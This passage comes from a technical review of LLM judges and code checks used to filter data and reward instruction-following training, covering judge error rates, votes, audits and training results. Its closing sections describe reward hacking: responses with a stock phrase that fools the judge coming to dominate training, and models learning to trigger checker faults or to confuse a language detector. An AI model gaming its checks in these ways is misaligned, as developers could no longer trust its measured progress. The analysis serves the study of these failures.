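share of accepted responses that are truly good = [ pt / ( pt + (1 − p)f ) ]^n
```

The Shakespeare instruction with its word limit has four constraints, so n = 4. The example assumes p = 0.75, close to the share of constraints met in IF-RewardBench, and t = 0.95. The table compares two illustrative judges, one with f = 0.2 and a more lenient one with f = 0.5.

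| | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 34% | 49% |
| Accepted and truly good | 26% | 26% |
| Accepted but flawed | 8% | 23% |
| Truly good, as a share of those accepted | 76% | 52% |

Both judges accept the same good responses. The extra responses that the lenient judge accepts are all flawed, and they make up almost a third of its dataset. A higher pass rate can therefore mean a more lenient judge rather than better responses, so a figure such as UltraIF's 85% pass rate is hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. When Pan and colleagues had several judges grade the same responses from a small Qwen model, GPT-5.1 judged that the responses met 55% of the constraints, while GPT-4o judged that they met 80%.

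The false rejection rate has much less effect on purity. If t falls from 0.95 to 0.85 with f at 0.2, the filter accepts 22% of responses instead of 34%, but 74% of those are still good. The main drawback is having to sample more responses to collect the same amount of data.

False rejections can still make a filter useless if there are enough questions. With 12 questions and t = 0.95, the filter would discard almost half of all perfect responses. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a report had to pass every check. Three Claude judges passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with six hand-written checks, but at most 4.2% with a model-written checklist. Changing the judge made little difference, so the false rejections came mainly from the questions.

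More constraints also reduce purity.

| Constraints | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 85% |
| 2 | 87% | 72% |
| 4 | 76% | 52% |
| 8 | 58% | 27% |

Better candidate responses make the filtered data much cleaner. If responses meet each constraint 90% of the time instead of 75%, even the lenient judge's dataset is 80% good, a higher share than the stricter judge's dataset has with the weaker candidates. The gain may be smaller in practice, because strong models' responses are harder for judges to grade.

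Real constraints and errors aren't independent. A response that meets one constraint is often more likely to meet the others, which would make the filtered data purer than the formula predicts. Errors also cluster on certain constraints. Suppose the judge accepts 65% of violations of Shakespeare's tone but 5% of violations of each of the other three constraints, which keeps the average at 20%. The purity barely changes, at 77%. But about 19% of the accepted responses now have the wrong tone, while fewer than 2% break any given one of the other constraints, so training on this data would repeatedly show the model the same mistake.

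A developer also can't work out f from a published F1 score. Suppose one judge catches 55% of violations and is right in 90% of its "no" verdicts, while another catches 90% and is right in 55%. Both have an F1 of 0.68 on violated constraints, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. With a quarter of constraints violated and four constraints per instruction, the first judge would accept 52% of responses, 57% of them good. The second would accept only 12%, 84% of them good. Averaging F1 over many instructions, as Wen and colleagues do, loses even more of this information.

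### Reasoning and separate questions

Asking the judge to reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate. Pan and colleagues compared this with asking for the verdict alone. They also compared asking one question per call with sending the whole checklist at once. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met constraints and on violated ones, so guessing scores 50%.

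| Method | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One question per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One question per call, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Each change raised both judges' scores by about 7 to 12 points. The test may exaggerate the benefit of separate questions, because many of its labels came from models that had answered one question at a time. Reasoning also helped GLM-4.6, whose rank correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when Wen and colleagues turned off extended reasoning.

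However, reasoning can make verdicts less consistent. In MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues tested four models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the balanced score of all four, but it made three of them change their verdicts more often when given the same prompt again. Getting the full benefit may therefore require several samples.

The case for asking each question in a separate call is stronger when the response is long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, a test set of 2,458 human-labelled verdicts. Some verdicts are on research reports of about 7,000 tokens, and others are on records of AI agents writing code, which average 49,000 tokens. On the reports, putting two to four questions in a call changed balanced accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On the coding records, all six judges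 lost accuracy with four or five questions per call, often by more than 20 points.

Most instruction-following responses are far shorter than either, so UltraIF's practice of asking all the questions in one call may reduce accuracy less than the coding results suggest. However, Pan and colleagues also found a clear loss of accuracy on ordinary chatbot responses.

### Majority votes

A developer can also ask the same judge each question several times and take the majority verdict. This improves accuracy on questions the judge usually gets right, but reduces it on questions the judge usually gets wrong. For example, if the judge answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five will be correct 84% of the time. If it answers correctly only 30% of the time, under the same assumption, the majority will be correct 16% of the time.

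Wen and colleagues found that five votes raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.484. Seven votes gave the same result, and nine gave a slightly lower one. Qwen3 32B gained only about 0.01 from three votes and nothing more from additional votes. Peng and colleagues likewise got most of the benefit from three to five votes.

They also show that majority voting can make a judge less accurate when its errors are consistent. On about 20% of the coding questions, gpt-oss-120b was wrong in most of nine attempts. On these questions, a single attempt was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time. A majority of all nine was never right, because these were the questions that most of the nine attempts got wrong. Overall, nine votes left this judge 3.6 points less accurate than one.

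A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best single judge. The models' errors should differ, but weak judges can still outvote a strong one. Pan and colleagues tested voting with four judges. On questions where the judges disagreed, the majority was right 69.5% of the time, while the best single judge was right 79.9% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three judges was less accurate than the best available judge on every dataset, by up to 14.7 points.

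A unanimous verdict is more reliable. When all four of Pan and colleagues' judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. A filter could require a "yes" from every judge. With two judges like the stricter one above (t = 0.95, f = 0.2) and independent errors, the false acceptance rate would fall to 4%. The filter would accept 22% of responses, and 94% of those would be good.

It is unclear whether errors are independent enough for this. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average overlap of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a model built for this kind of decision, and found that the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer every time. Some of the reference labels may themselves be wrong, but judges clearly can share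 mistakes.

### Stronger judges

Voting can't fix errors that a judge makes consistently, but a better judge makes fewer of them. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges. On research reports, the best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with an average of 94.5% for the human annotators. On coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. These judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

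These results are more favourable than those from IF-RewardBench, partly because Peng and colleagues removed questions that were ambiguous or a matter of taste. They suggest that strong judges can do nearly as well as people when the question has a clear answer. The judges still sometimes accept partial evidence or add requirements of their own. One question asked whether the output was in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

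Small judges varied widely in accuracy. Qwen3.5 9B reached 88.1% on research reports, while the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6%, barely better than guessing. The gap between Qwen's 88.1% and Gemini's 94.7% widens in the filtered data. If each judge's errors were equally common in both directions, then with p = 0.75 and four constraints, the formula gives a dataset that is 84% good with Qwen and 93% good with Gemini.

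Telling a judge to be strict is easier than replacing it, but the results are hard to predict. On coding records, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5 27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points. GPT-5.4 was already too strict on coding and tended to be too lenient on research reports, so the same instruction wouldn't suit both tasks.

### Auditing the judge

To know how a judge performs on a particular dataset, a developer has to compare some of its verdicts with human labels. A single agreement figure isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many of the errors are wrong yeses and how many are wrong noes. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two experts check a GPT-4o-mini judge on 250 responses. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. The paper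 calls this "a high degree of reliability", but it doesn't name the statistic or report the two kinds of error separately.

Their constraints also make agreement easy. On each of six of the eight constraints it assessed, such as having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions, the judge passed every model's responses at least 92% of the time. If nearly all the correct answers are "yes", a judge can agree with experts most of the time without catching any violations.

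Zhu recommends reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, both overall and for each checklist question. Statistics that need no human labels can't replace these rates. A common measure of consistency among a checklist's items was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct answers, so it didn't reflect the judge's errors.

An audit needs enough violated constraints to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely. Suppose annotators label 400 verdicts, 100 of them on violated constraints, and the judge accepted 20 of those 100. The estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. With p = 0.75, t = 0.95 and four constraints, that range implies that between 68% and 83% of the filtered data could be good. The Java judge accepted no bad merges, but it was tested on only about 111, so its actual false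 acceptance rate could be almost 3%.

A more direct check is to label a random sample of the responses that the filter accepted. The share that meet every constraint estimates the dataset's purity without assuming independence. A second sample, from the rejected responses, shows how many good ones the filter discards.

*Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used a judge to select training examples and found eight false rejections and one false acceptance in a small audit. The paper treats this balance as favourable because false rejections only make the dataset smaller. That is true if the rejected examples resemble those that remain. If the judge mainly rejects good answers that take an unusual approach, the dataset also loses variety.

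Counting errors by question shows which questions to fix. In Zhu's test, 5 of 130 checklist questions accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Rewriting and calibrating those five, as Mehta and colleagues do for single questions, could remove more errors than taking several extra votes on every question. For online training, the developer would need to repeat the audit during training, since the model being trained can learn to trigger errors that were rare at the start.

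## What models gain from training on questions, code or both

A filter that makes many errors can still improve a dataset. In the earlier example with four constraints, 32% of unfiltered responses were flawless, and filtering with even the lenient judge raised that share to 52%. Researchers have to train a model on such data to find out how much it learns.

### UltraIF and AutoIF with 10,000 examples each

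An and colleagues compared UltraIF, which filters with yes/no questions, with AutoIF, which filters mainly with model-written programs. They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 10,000 examples from each method, with Llama 3.1 70B as the supervising model. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the 8B model on 10,000 ShareGPT examples.

| Test set | Who grades | ShareGPT | AutoIF | UltraIF |
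|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | Programs | 44.0 | 47.1 | 54.0 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | Programs | 18.5 | 20.5 | 22.3 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | Programs | 33.2 | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| InFoBench | A judge | 81.6 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| FollowBench, soft | A judge | 59.6 | 60.4 | 59.5 |

UltraIF's largest lead is about 37 of the 541 prompts in IFEval. This is surprising because yes/no questions are meant to cover constraints that programs can't check, and IFEval contains only constraints that programs can check. On the two judge-graded test sets, UltraIF did about as well as ordinary ShareGPT data. There may have been little left to gain, since Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model scores only 81.3 on InFoBench and 63.4 on FollowBench.

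Results outside instruction following were mixed. UltraIF's model scored lower than AutoIF's on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (48.6% compared with 51.5%), and on a coding test (43.9% compared with 46.3%). It scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions (12.2% compared with 9.2%).

UltraIF and AutoIF use different instructions as well as different filters, so these results don't show that questions are a better filter than code. UltraIF's constraints come from a model trained on real users' instructions, while AutoIF's are variants of a short hand-written list. UltraIF can also combine several constraints in one instruction, which Pyatkin and colleagues found helpful when they trained with code checks. A fairer test would apply both filters to the same instructions and candidate responses.

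### UltraIF's pass rates and the value of its filter

An and colleagues report that 85% of UltraIF's samples passed when they made fine-tuning data and 60% when they made preference pairs, compared with 20% and 26% for AutoIF. They present this as a three- to fivefold saving, although the pass rates differ by factors of about 4.3 and 2.3.

Some of the saving is probably real, because UltraComposer writes constraints to suit the request and so should produce fewer impossible combinations than AutoIF's random pairing. But a lenient judge also raises the pass rate. Suppose each instruction has three constraints and errors are independent. A perfect judge would pass 85% of responses if 85% met all three constraints. A judge that accepts every met constraint and half of the violated ones would also pass 85% if only 72% met all three.

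The more useful evidence is an ablation in which An and colleagues left out the filter. Performance fell by 3.35 to 5.36 points, with larger drops on instructions that had more constraints. They say only that the experiment was at the fine-tuning stage, not whether the judge was the 70-billion-parameter Llama or the 8-billion-parameter one they used elsewhere.

Either would be a weak judge by the standards of IF-RewardBench, where Llama models of both sizes ranked responses far less accurately than people did. So it seems a weak judge can still make a useful filter, probably because it catches the worst failures, such as responses that ignore a constraint completely.

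### Scaling up with a smaller supervisor

In a second setting, An and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter supervisor with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model they were training. The Instruct model wrote and graded the responses. The researchers then scaled this setting to 175,000 fine-tuning examples and 20,000 preference pairs.

| Test set | 70B supervisor, 10,000 examples | 8B supervisor, 10,000 examples | 8B supervisor, scaled up | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
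|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 54.0 | 55.8 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 22.3 | 28.1 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| LiveBench | 42.2 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| InFoBench | 81.9 | 77.8 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| FollowBench, soft | 59.5 | 55.9 | 62.6 | 63.4 |

An and colleagues conclude that the smaller supervisor works better. That holds for the first three test sets, but the larger supervisor led by about four points on both judge-graded sets. Since the supervisor both writes and grades, these results can't show which of the two caused the difference.

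The scaled-up model beat Meta's on IFEval and came close on most of the other test sets. An and colleagues call this a milestone because their data was public and far smaller than Meta's. However, Meta's model had written the responses in that data, so the scaled-up model was partly copying the model it was compared with. It also scored only 68.0% on GSM8K, well below the 80.8% scored by Meta's model.

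In another experiment, An and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data it had generated itself, so it could not benefit from copying a better model. Its IFEval scores rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Selecting which responses to train on probably caused some of the gain. The prompt used to generate the responses may also have contributed, because it told the model to follow the constraints strictly, and training can teach a model to do this without the reminder.

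### Changing only the checker

Dash and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the source of the reward and keeping the model and training prompts the same. Rewards from their judges produced about 70% of the IFEval gain that rewards from code did. Shorter runs, stopped after 200 steps, show where the judges' rewards fell short.

In these runs, the model reached 87.2% when code supplied the reward. The difference between that score and the score when a judge checked the true list of constraints must come from the judging. Any further drop when the judge used DeepSeek R1's checklists instead must come from the questions in them.

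| Source of the loss | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the true constraints instead of running code | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Using model-written questions instead of the true constraints | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

With either judge, imperfect questions did more harm than imperfect verdicts. A developer with a reasonably good judge might therefore gain more from better checklists than from a larger judge. However, the constraints were simple ones of the types used in IFEval, and imperfect verdicts would probably do more harm on constraints about tone or style.

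When Dash and colleagues used a weak judge, a copy of the untrained model, training left the score almost unchanged (73.9% before, 73.8% after). In UltraIF, by contrast, a model improved by training on responses it had graded itself. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so it's unclear how good a judge has to be before it helps.

Training with the larger judges also came with small gains in maths, even though the prompts contained no maths problems. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 87.6% to 89.6% with the smaller of these judges and to 90.2% with the larger. With checks run by code, the score was 87.8%. Dash and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on responses from the 120-billion-parameter model, without reinforcement learning, which raised the IFEval score to 81.9% but lowered the MATH500 score to 83.6%.

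### RLCF with code, a judge or both

Dash and colleagues used only constraints that code can check. Real instructions also contain constraints that code can't check, as do those in WildChecklists, the dataset behind RLCF. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports results with either half of RLCF's scoring removed. The figures are hard satisfaction rates on FollowBench for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already had instruction training.

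| Scoring used in training | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Code only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

On average, code alone and the judge alone helped equally, and the combination helped most. The judge alone did best on format, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that code improves format while the judge improves everything else. The combination's entire lead came from content constraints, which limit what an answer may cover and are usually hard to check with code.

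The content scores differ by multiples of 0.8 points, which implies 125 test instructions, so the 11-point lead over the judge alone is about 14 instructions. With only one reported result for each version, the evidence for combining the two checks is encouraging but not strong.

When training started from the base model, which had no instruction training, adding code checks to the judge gave worse results than using the judge alone. The hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench rose from 38.8% to 55.3% with the judge alone, but only to 51.7% with both. On Arena-Hard, the judge-only model won 23.1% of comparisons with GPT-4, and the model trained with both won 19.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on chatbot conversations scored 55.8% on FollowBench, about the same as the judge-only model.

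The paper doesn't explain this, but one of its examples suggests a reason. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response was a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. The judge gave it 0 and the code gave it 100, so their average would be 50. A base model probably produces more text like this, especially since RLCF samples responses with a setting that makes them unusually random. Code that checks one narrow property would then often reward nonsense.

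### Checklists compared with other feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with several kinds of feedback that use no checklist. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models. The "judge without a checklist" is the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that RLCF uses. It gets a nearly identical prompt and gives 25 scores per response, but it grades the response as a whole.

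| Feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

RLCF was the only method in the table that improved all four scores. The reward models did almost as well on InFoBench but lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench. Skywork was slightly better than RLCF on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, another test of general chatbot quality. Skywork won 44.8% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and RLCF won 36.2%. Checklists seem to help most when the instruction contains explicit requirements.

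The judge without a checklist made the model worse on all four test sets. With a checklist but no code, the same judge raised the FollowBench score to 73.8%, 3.5 points higher than without the checklist. Adding code raised it another 1.5 points. For this model, splitting the instruction into questions therefore helped more than adding code.

A reward model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how useful it was for training. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the response people prefer, Skywork was right on 89.9% of the difficult chat examples, compared with 80.7% for the checklists. Yet training with Skywork produced a model that was worse at following instructions with many constraints than training with the checklists did.

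### VerIF's division of labour

*VerIF* uses code to check "hard" constraints, which simple rules can verify, such as length and keywords. It uses a judge for "soft" constraints, which depend on meaning, such as style. The code returns 1 if the response meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise. The judge does the same for all the soft constraints in a single call. The reward is the average of these two scores, so a response gets 0, 0.5 or 1.

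For the Shakespeare instruction, a response in the right tone that recommends ten Chinese books in 230 words would get 0.5. One that stays under 200 words but has the wrong tone and recommends only four books would also get 0.5, because the judge gives a single verdict on the soft constraints, no matter how many the response breaks.

The main experiment started from the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Online training used 16 responses per instruction, and the judge was QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering. The table includes CFBench, a test set that covers many kinds of constraints.

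| Checks used in training | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5 72B as judge for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

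The full method scored highest on IFEval and Multi-IF. It also beat the finished Tülu 3 model on IFEval, 84.5% to 79.7%, even though Tülu 3 had been trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and with code checks. Tülu 3 scored slightly higher on FollowBench, 70.3% to 68.6%.

Training with code alone raised the IFEval score by about six points but lowered CFBench from 63 to 59. The code left about three quarters of the constraints in the training data unchecked, so the model could earn a full reward while ignoring them. Even on IFEval, where programs do the grading, training with code alone was slightly worse than training with a judge that checked only soft constraints.

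The choice of judge affected IFEval scores more than the use of code did. Having QwQ-32B check every constraint, without code, lowered the score by 2.8 points compared with the full method. Keeping the code but replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, lowered it by 7.6 points. The second drop may have been larger because the judge gives a single verdict on all soft constraints, so it has to check several things before answering.

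A small model can be a good judge. *VerIF* also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The model trained with this judge reached 80.0% on IFEval, three points more than with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The small judge ran on one graphics processor instead of eight and graded a batch in two minutes instead of three.

In *VerIF*'s earlier test of picking the better of two responses, code was right 48.6% of the time overall and the judge, QwQ-32B, 37.4%. That accuracy didn't predict training results, since training with code alone did worse on every test set than training with the judge alone. Accuracy on a particular mix of constraints doesn't show what a checker leaves unchecked in the training data.

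### Other training methods since late 2025

Meta relied entirely on a judge model in the training that He and colleagues describe. They first used human-written examples to train one model to write checklists and another to grade responses. The grader's agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. This required human labels on responses to about 19,000 prompts, which few academic groups could afford.

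They then used the trained grader to supply rewards for Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than the ones above.

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The IFEval score hardly changed because the model was already close to the maximum score. IFEval is therefore no longer much help in comparing checkers for strong models. The AdvancedIF gain is more convincing because o3-mini graded the test using checklists written by experts, while training used a different grader.

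*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses either a program or a judge to check each constraint in its 30,000 training examples, and the reward is the share of constraints met. This gives different rewards to a response that misses one soft constraint and a response that misses five, which VerIF's two verdicts do not.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the dataset raised FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate from 57.1% to 61.8% for a Llama model and from 59.6% to 63.2% for a Qwen model. IFEval scores rose by about one point or less. No training run used only code or only the judge, so it's unclear how much each contributed to these gains.

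On their own test set, which has four levels of difficulty, the share of fully correct responses fell at the easiest level for Llama, from 18.5% to 17.0%, and at the middle two levels for Qwen, although they describe the improvement as consistent across levels.

That test set also shows how hard it is to compare constraints graded in different ways. At the easiest level, Gemini 2.5 Pro met all the judge-checked constraints in 91.5% of responses but all the code-checked ones in only 25.5%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the code-checked constraints are harder. They may well be right, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, which Pan and colleagues found considerably more lenient than GPT-5.1.

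In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated the two checks into stages. The first is preference training on soft constraints, which compares each good response with several bad ones at once. To get the bad responses, they removed a soft constraint from the instruction or reversed its meaning, then had a model answer the altered version. For the Shakespeare instruction, they might drop the tone constraint or replace it with a request for plain modern English. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which code checks only the hard constraints.

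This approach relies less on a judge, because the developer already knows which constraint the worse response was written to violate. The good responses still need to be checked, and Hong and colleagues did this with a combination of code, a model's verdicts and human review.

Their model-written programs were 96.3% accurate on about 1,000 constraints. Their instructions have about four hard constraints each, so if faults are independent, roughly one instruction in seven has at least one faulty program. Hard constraints make up 53% of their dataset, about twice the estimates for VerInstruct. The share of constraints that code can check therefore depends heavily on how developers build their instructions.

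### Choosing a checker for each constraint

These results support using code when a program can decide exactly whether a response meets a constraint and someone has tested that program. They support using a model judge when the decision depends on meaning. If a program could check the relevant text but not find it, a model should extract the text and code should check it. The request also needs its own yes/no question, because a response can meet every constraint without doing what the user asked.

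| Part of the Shakespeare instruction | Checker | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | Code | Removes list numbers and counts the words |
| Ten books | Both | A model lists the titles, then a program removes duplicates and counts them |
| Chinese books | Judge | Checks each title against a stated meaning of "Chinese book" |
| Shakespeare's tone | Judge | Reads the whole response, not just the opening and closing |
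| Recommend books | Judge | Answers "Does the response recommend actual books by title?" |

The last row covers the request itself, which code checks can miss, as Yoon and colleagues showed.

Checking even one constraint with code makes the filtered data cleaner. With the stricter judge from the earlier calculation, 76% of the accepted responses met all four constraints. If a perfect program checked the word limit and the judge checked the other three, that share would rise to about 82%. With the lenient judge, it would rise from 52% to about 62%.

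Code checks should also run first, because they take much less compute than the judge. If a filter requires every check to pass, it can reject a 300-word response that fails a length check without sending it to the judge.

The same order can apply in online training. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which covers models that write code, recommends ignoring the judge's score when a response fails a program's check. It also recommends copying the program's constraints into the judge's prompt so that the two don't reward different things. RLCF and *VerIF* instead average the two results, so a response that fails the code check can still earn a substantial reward.

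Giving no credit to a response that fails a program's check makes sense for a word limit, where the program is simple and a failure is clear, but not for a program like AutoIF's rhyme checker, which would give zero to nearly every correct verse. Until someone has tested a program, it is safer to run it alongside the judge and inspect the responses where their results differ.

A developer who can build only one kind of check is usually better off with a judge, if the judge is good and the instructions are varied. In *VerIF*, the judge alone beat code alone by 7 points on IFEval and 11 on CFBench. Code alone is better when it can check every constraint, as in Dash and colleagues' experiment.

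## How training exploits the weaknesses of judges and code

Responses that exploit a judge's weakness may do little harm in one round of filtering, but they can come to dominate a model's output when the model trains on the judge's verdicts repeatedly. Suppose 2% of a model's responses contain a stock phrase that makes the judge accept them, and all of these are flawed. As in the earlier calculation, the other 98% have four constraints and meet each one 75% of the time, and the judge has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Suppose also that after each round of filtering, training makes the model's output match the accepted responses exactly.

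| Rounds of training | Responses the judge accepts | Flawless responses | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 31% | 2% |
| 1 | 68% | 72% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 88% | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 96% | 20% | 80% |

For the first three rounds, the filter improves the responses. By then almost every response without the phrase is flawless, but the judge still rejects 19% of those and none of the responses with the phrase, so the phrase keeps becoming more common. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

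This is reward hacking. Real training doesn't copy the accepted responses so exactly, but online reinforcement learning updates the model hundreds of times, so a small advantage has many chances to grow.

### Random errors and the factor J

Only some errors grow like this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, so a model can't make one more likely by changing anything else about the response. A systematic error depends on some other property, such as the response's format or a particular word, which a model can learn to produce or avoid.

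The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge checks one constraint, with a false acceptance rate of a and a false rejection rate of b. A "yes" earns a reward of 1 and a "no" earns 0.

```
expected reward if the response violates the constraint = a
expected reward if the response meets the constraint    = 1 − b

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b
```

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the average extra reward for following the constraint. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that answers at random or always answers "yes". If J is negative, responses that violate the constraint get more reward on average than responses that follow it. Of the two illustrative judges, the stricter has a J of 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75 and the more lenient has a J of 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

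Only the difference J matters because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. If a share q of the group meets the constraint, the average reward is a + Jq. Subtracting it leaves J(1 − q) for a response that meets the constraint and −Jq for one that doesn't, so errors shrink both values to J times their error-free size. GRPO then usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the errors also change. When half the group meets the constraint, the final gap between good and bad responses is 76% of its error-free size with the stricter judge and 50% with the lenient one.

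The same factor applies when the reward is the share of "yes" answers, so the expected reward is a plus J times the true share of constraints met. With the stricter judge, the expected reward is 0.76 for a response that meets three of the four Shakespeare constraints and 0.39 for one that meets a single constraint. The gap is 0.375 before rounding, while the true shares differ by 0.5.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the probability p of a bad response changes at the rate

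```
dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²
```

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether bad responses become rarer or more common. As long as J is positive, its size affects only the speed.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 steps.

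| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

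The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because their σ differs. When 85% of responses are bad, as is roughly the case here, σ is 0.44 if all the errors are false acceptances and 0.21 if they are all false rejections, so the formula predicts learning about twice as fast with false rejections. The order reverses when more than half the responses are good. False acceptances therefore slow learning the most on hard instructions, where the model usually fails.

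Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a frozen copy of its starting version. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves it closer to where it began. With this penalty, random errors reduce the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that tolerance of random errors also varies between models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a maths test with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. So a positive J, though necessary for learning, doesn't guarantee it.

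### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Many of the errors judges make are systematic, such as favoring confident prose. Egashira and colleagues studied the effect of such errors on training, using sums with several decimal numbers, which have known answers. With an accurate checker, they trained two small models from about 20% correct to about 90%. They then introduced one fault at a time into the checker.

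| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

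Systematic false rejections did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the other model found a way to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

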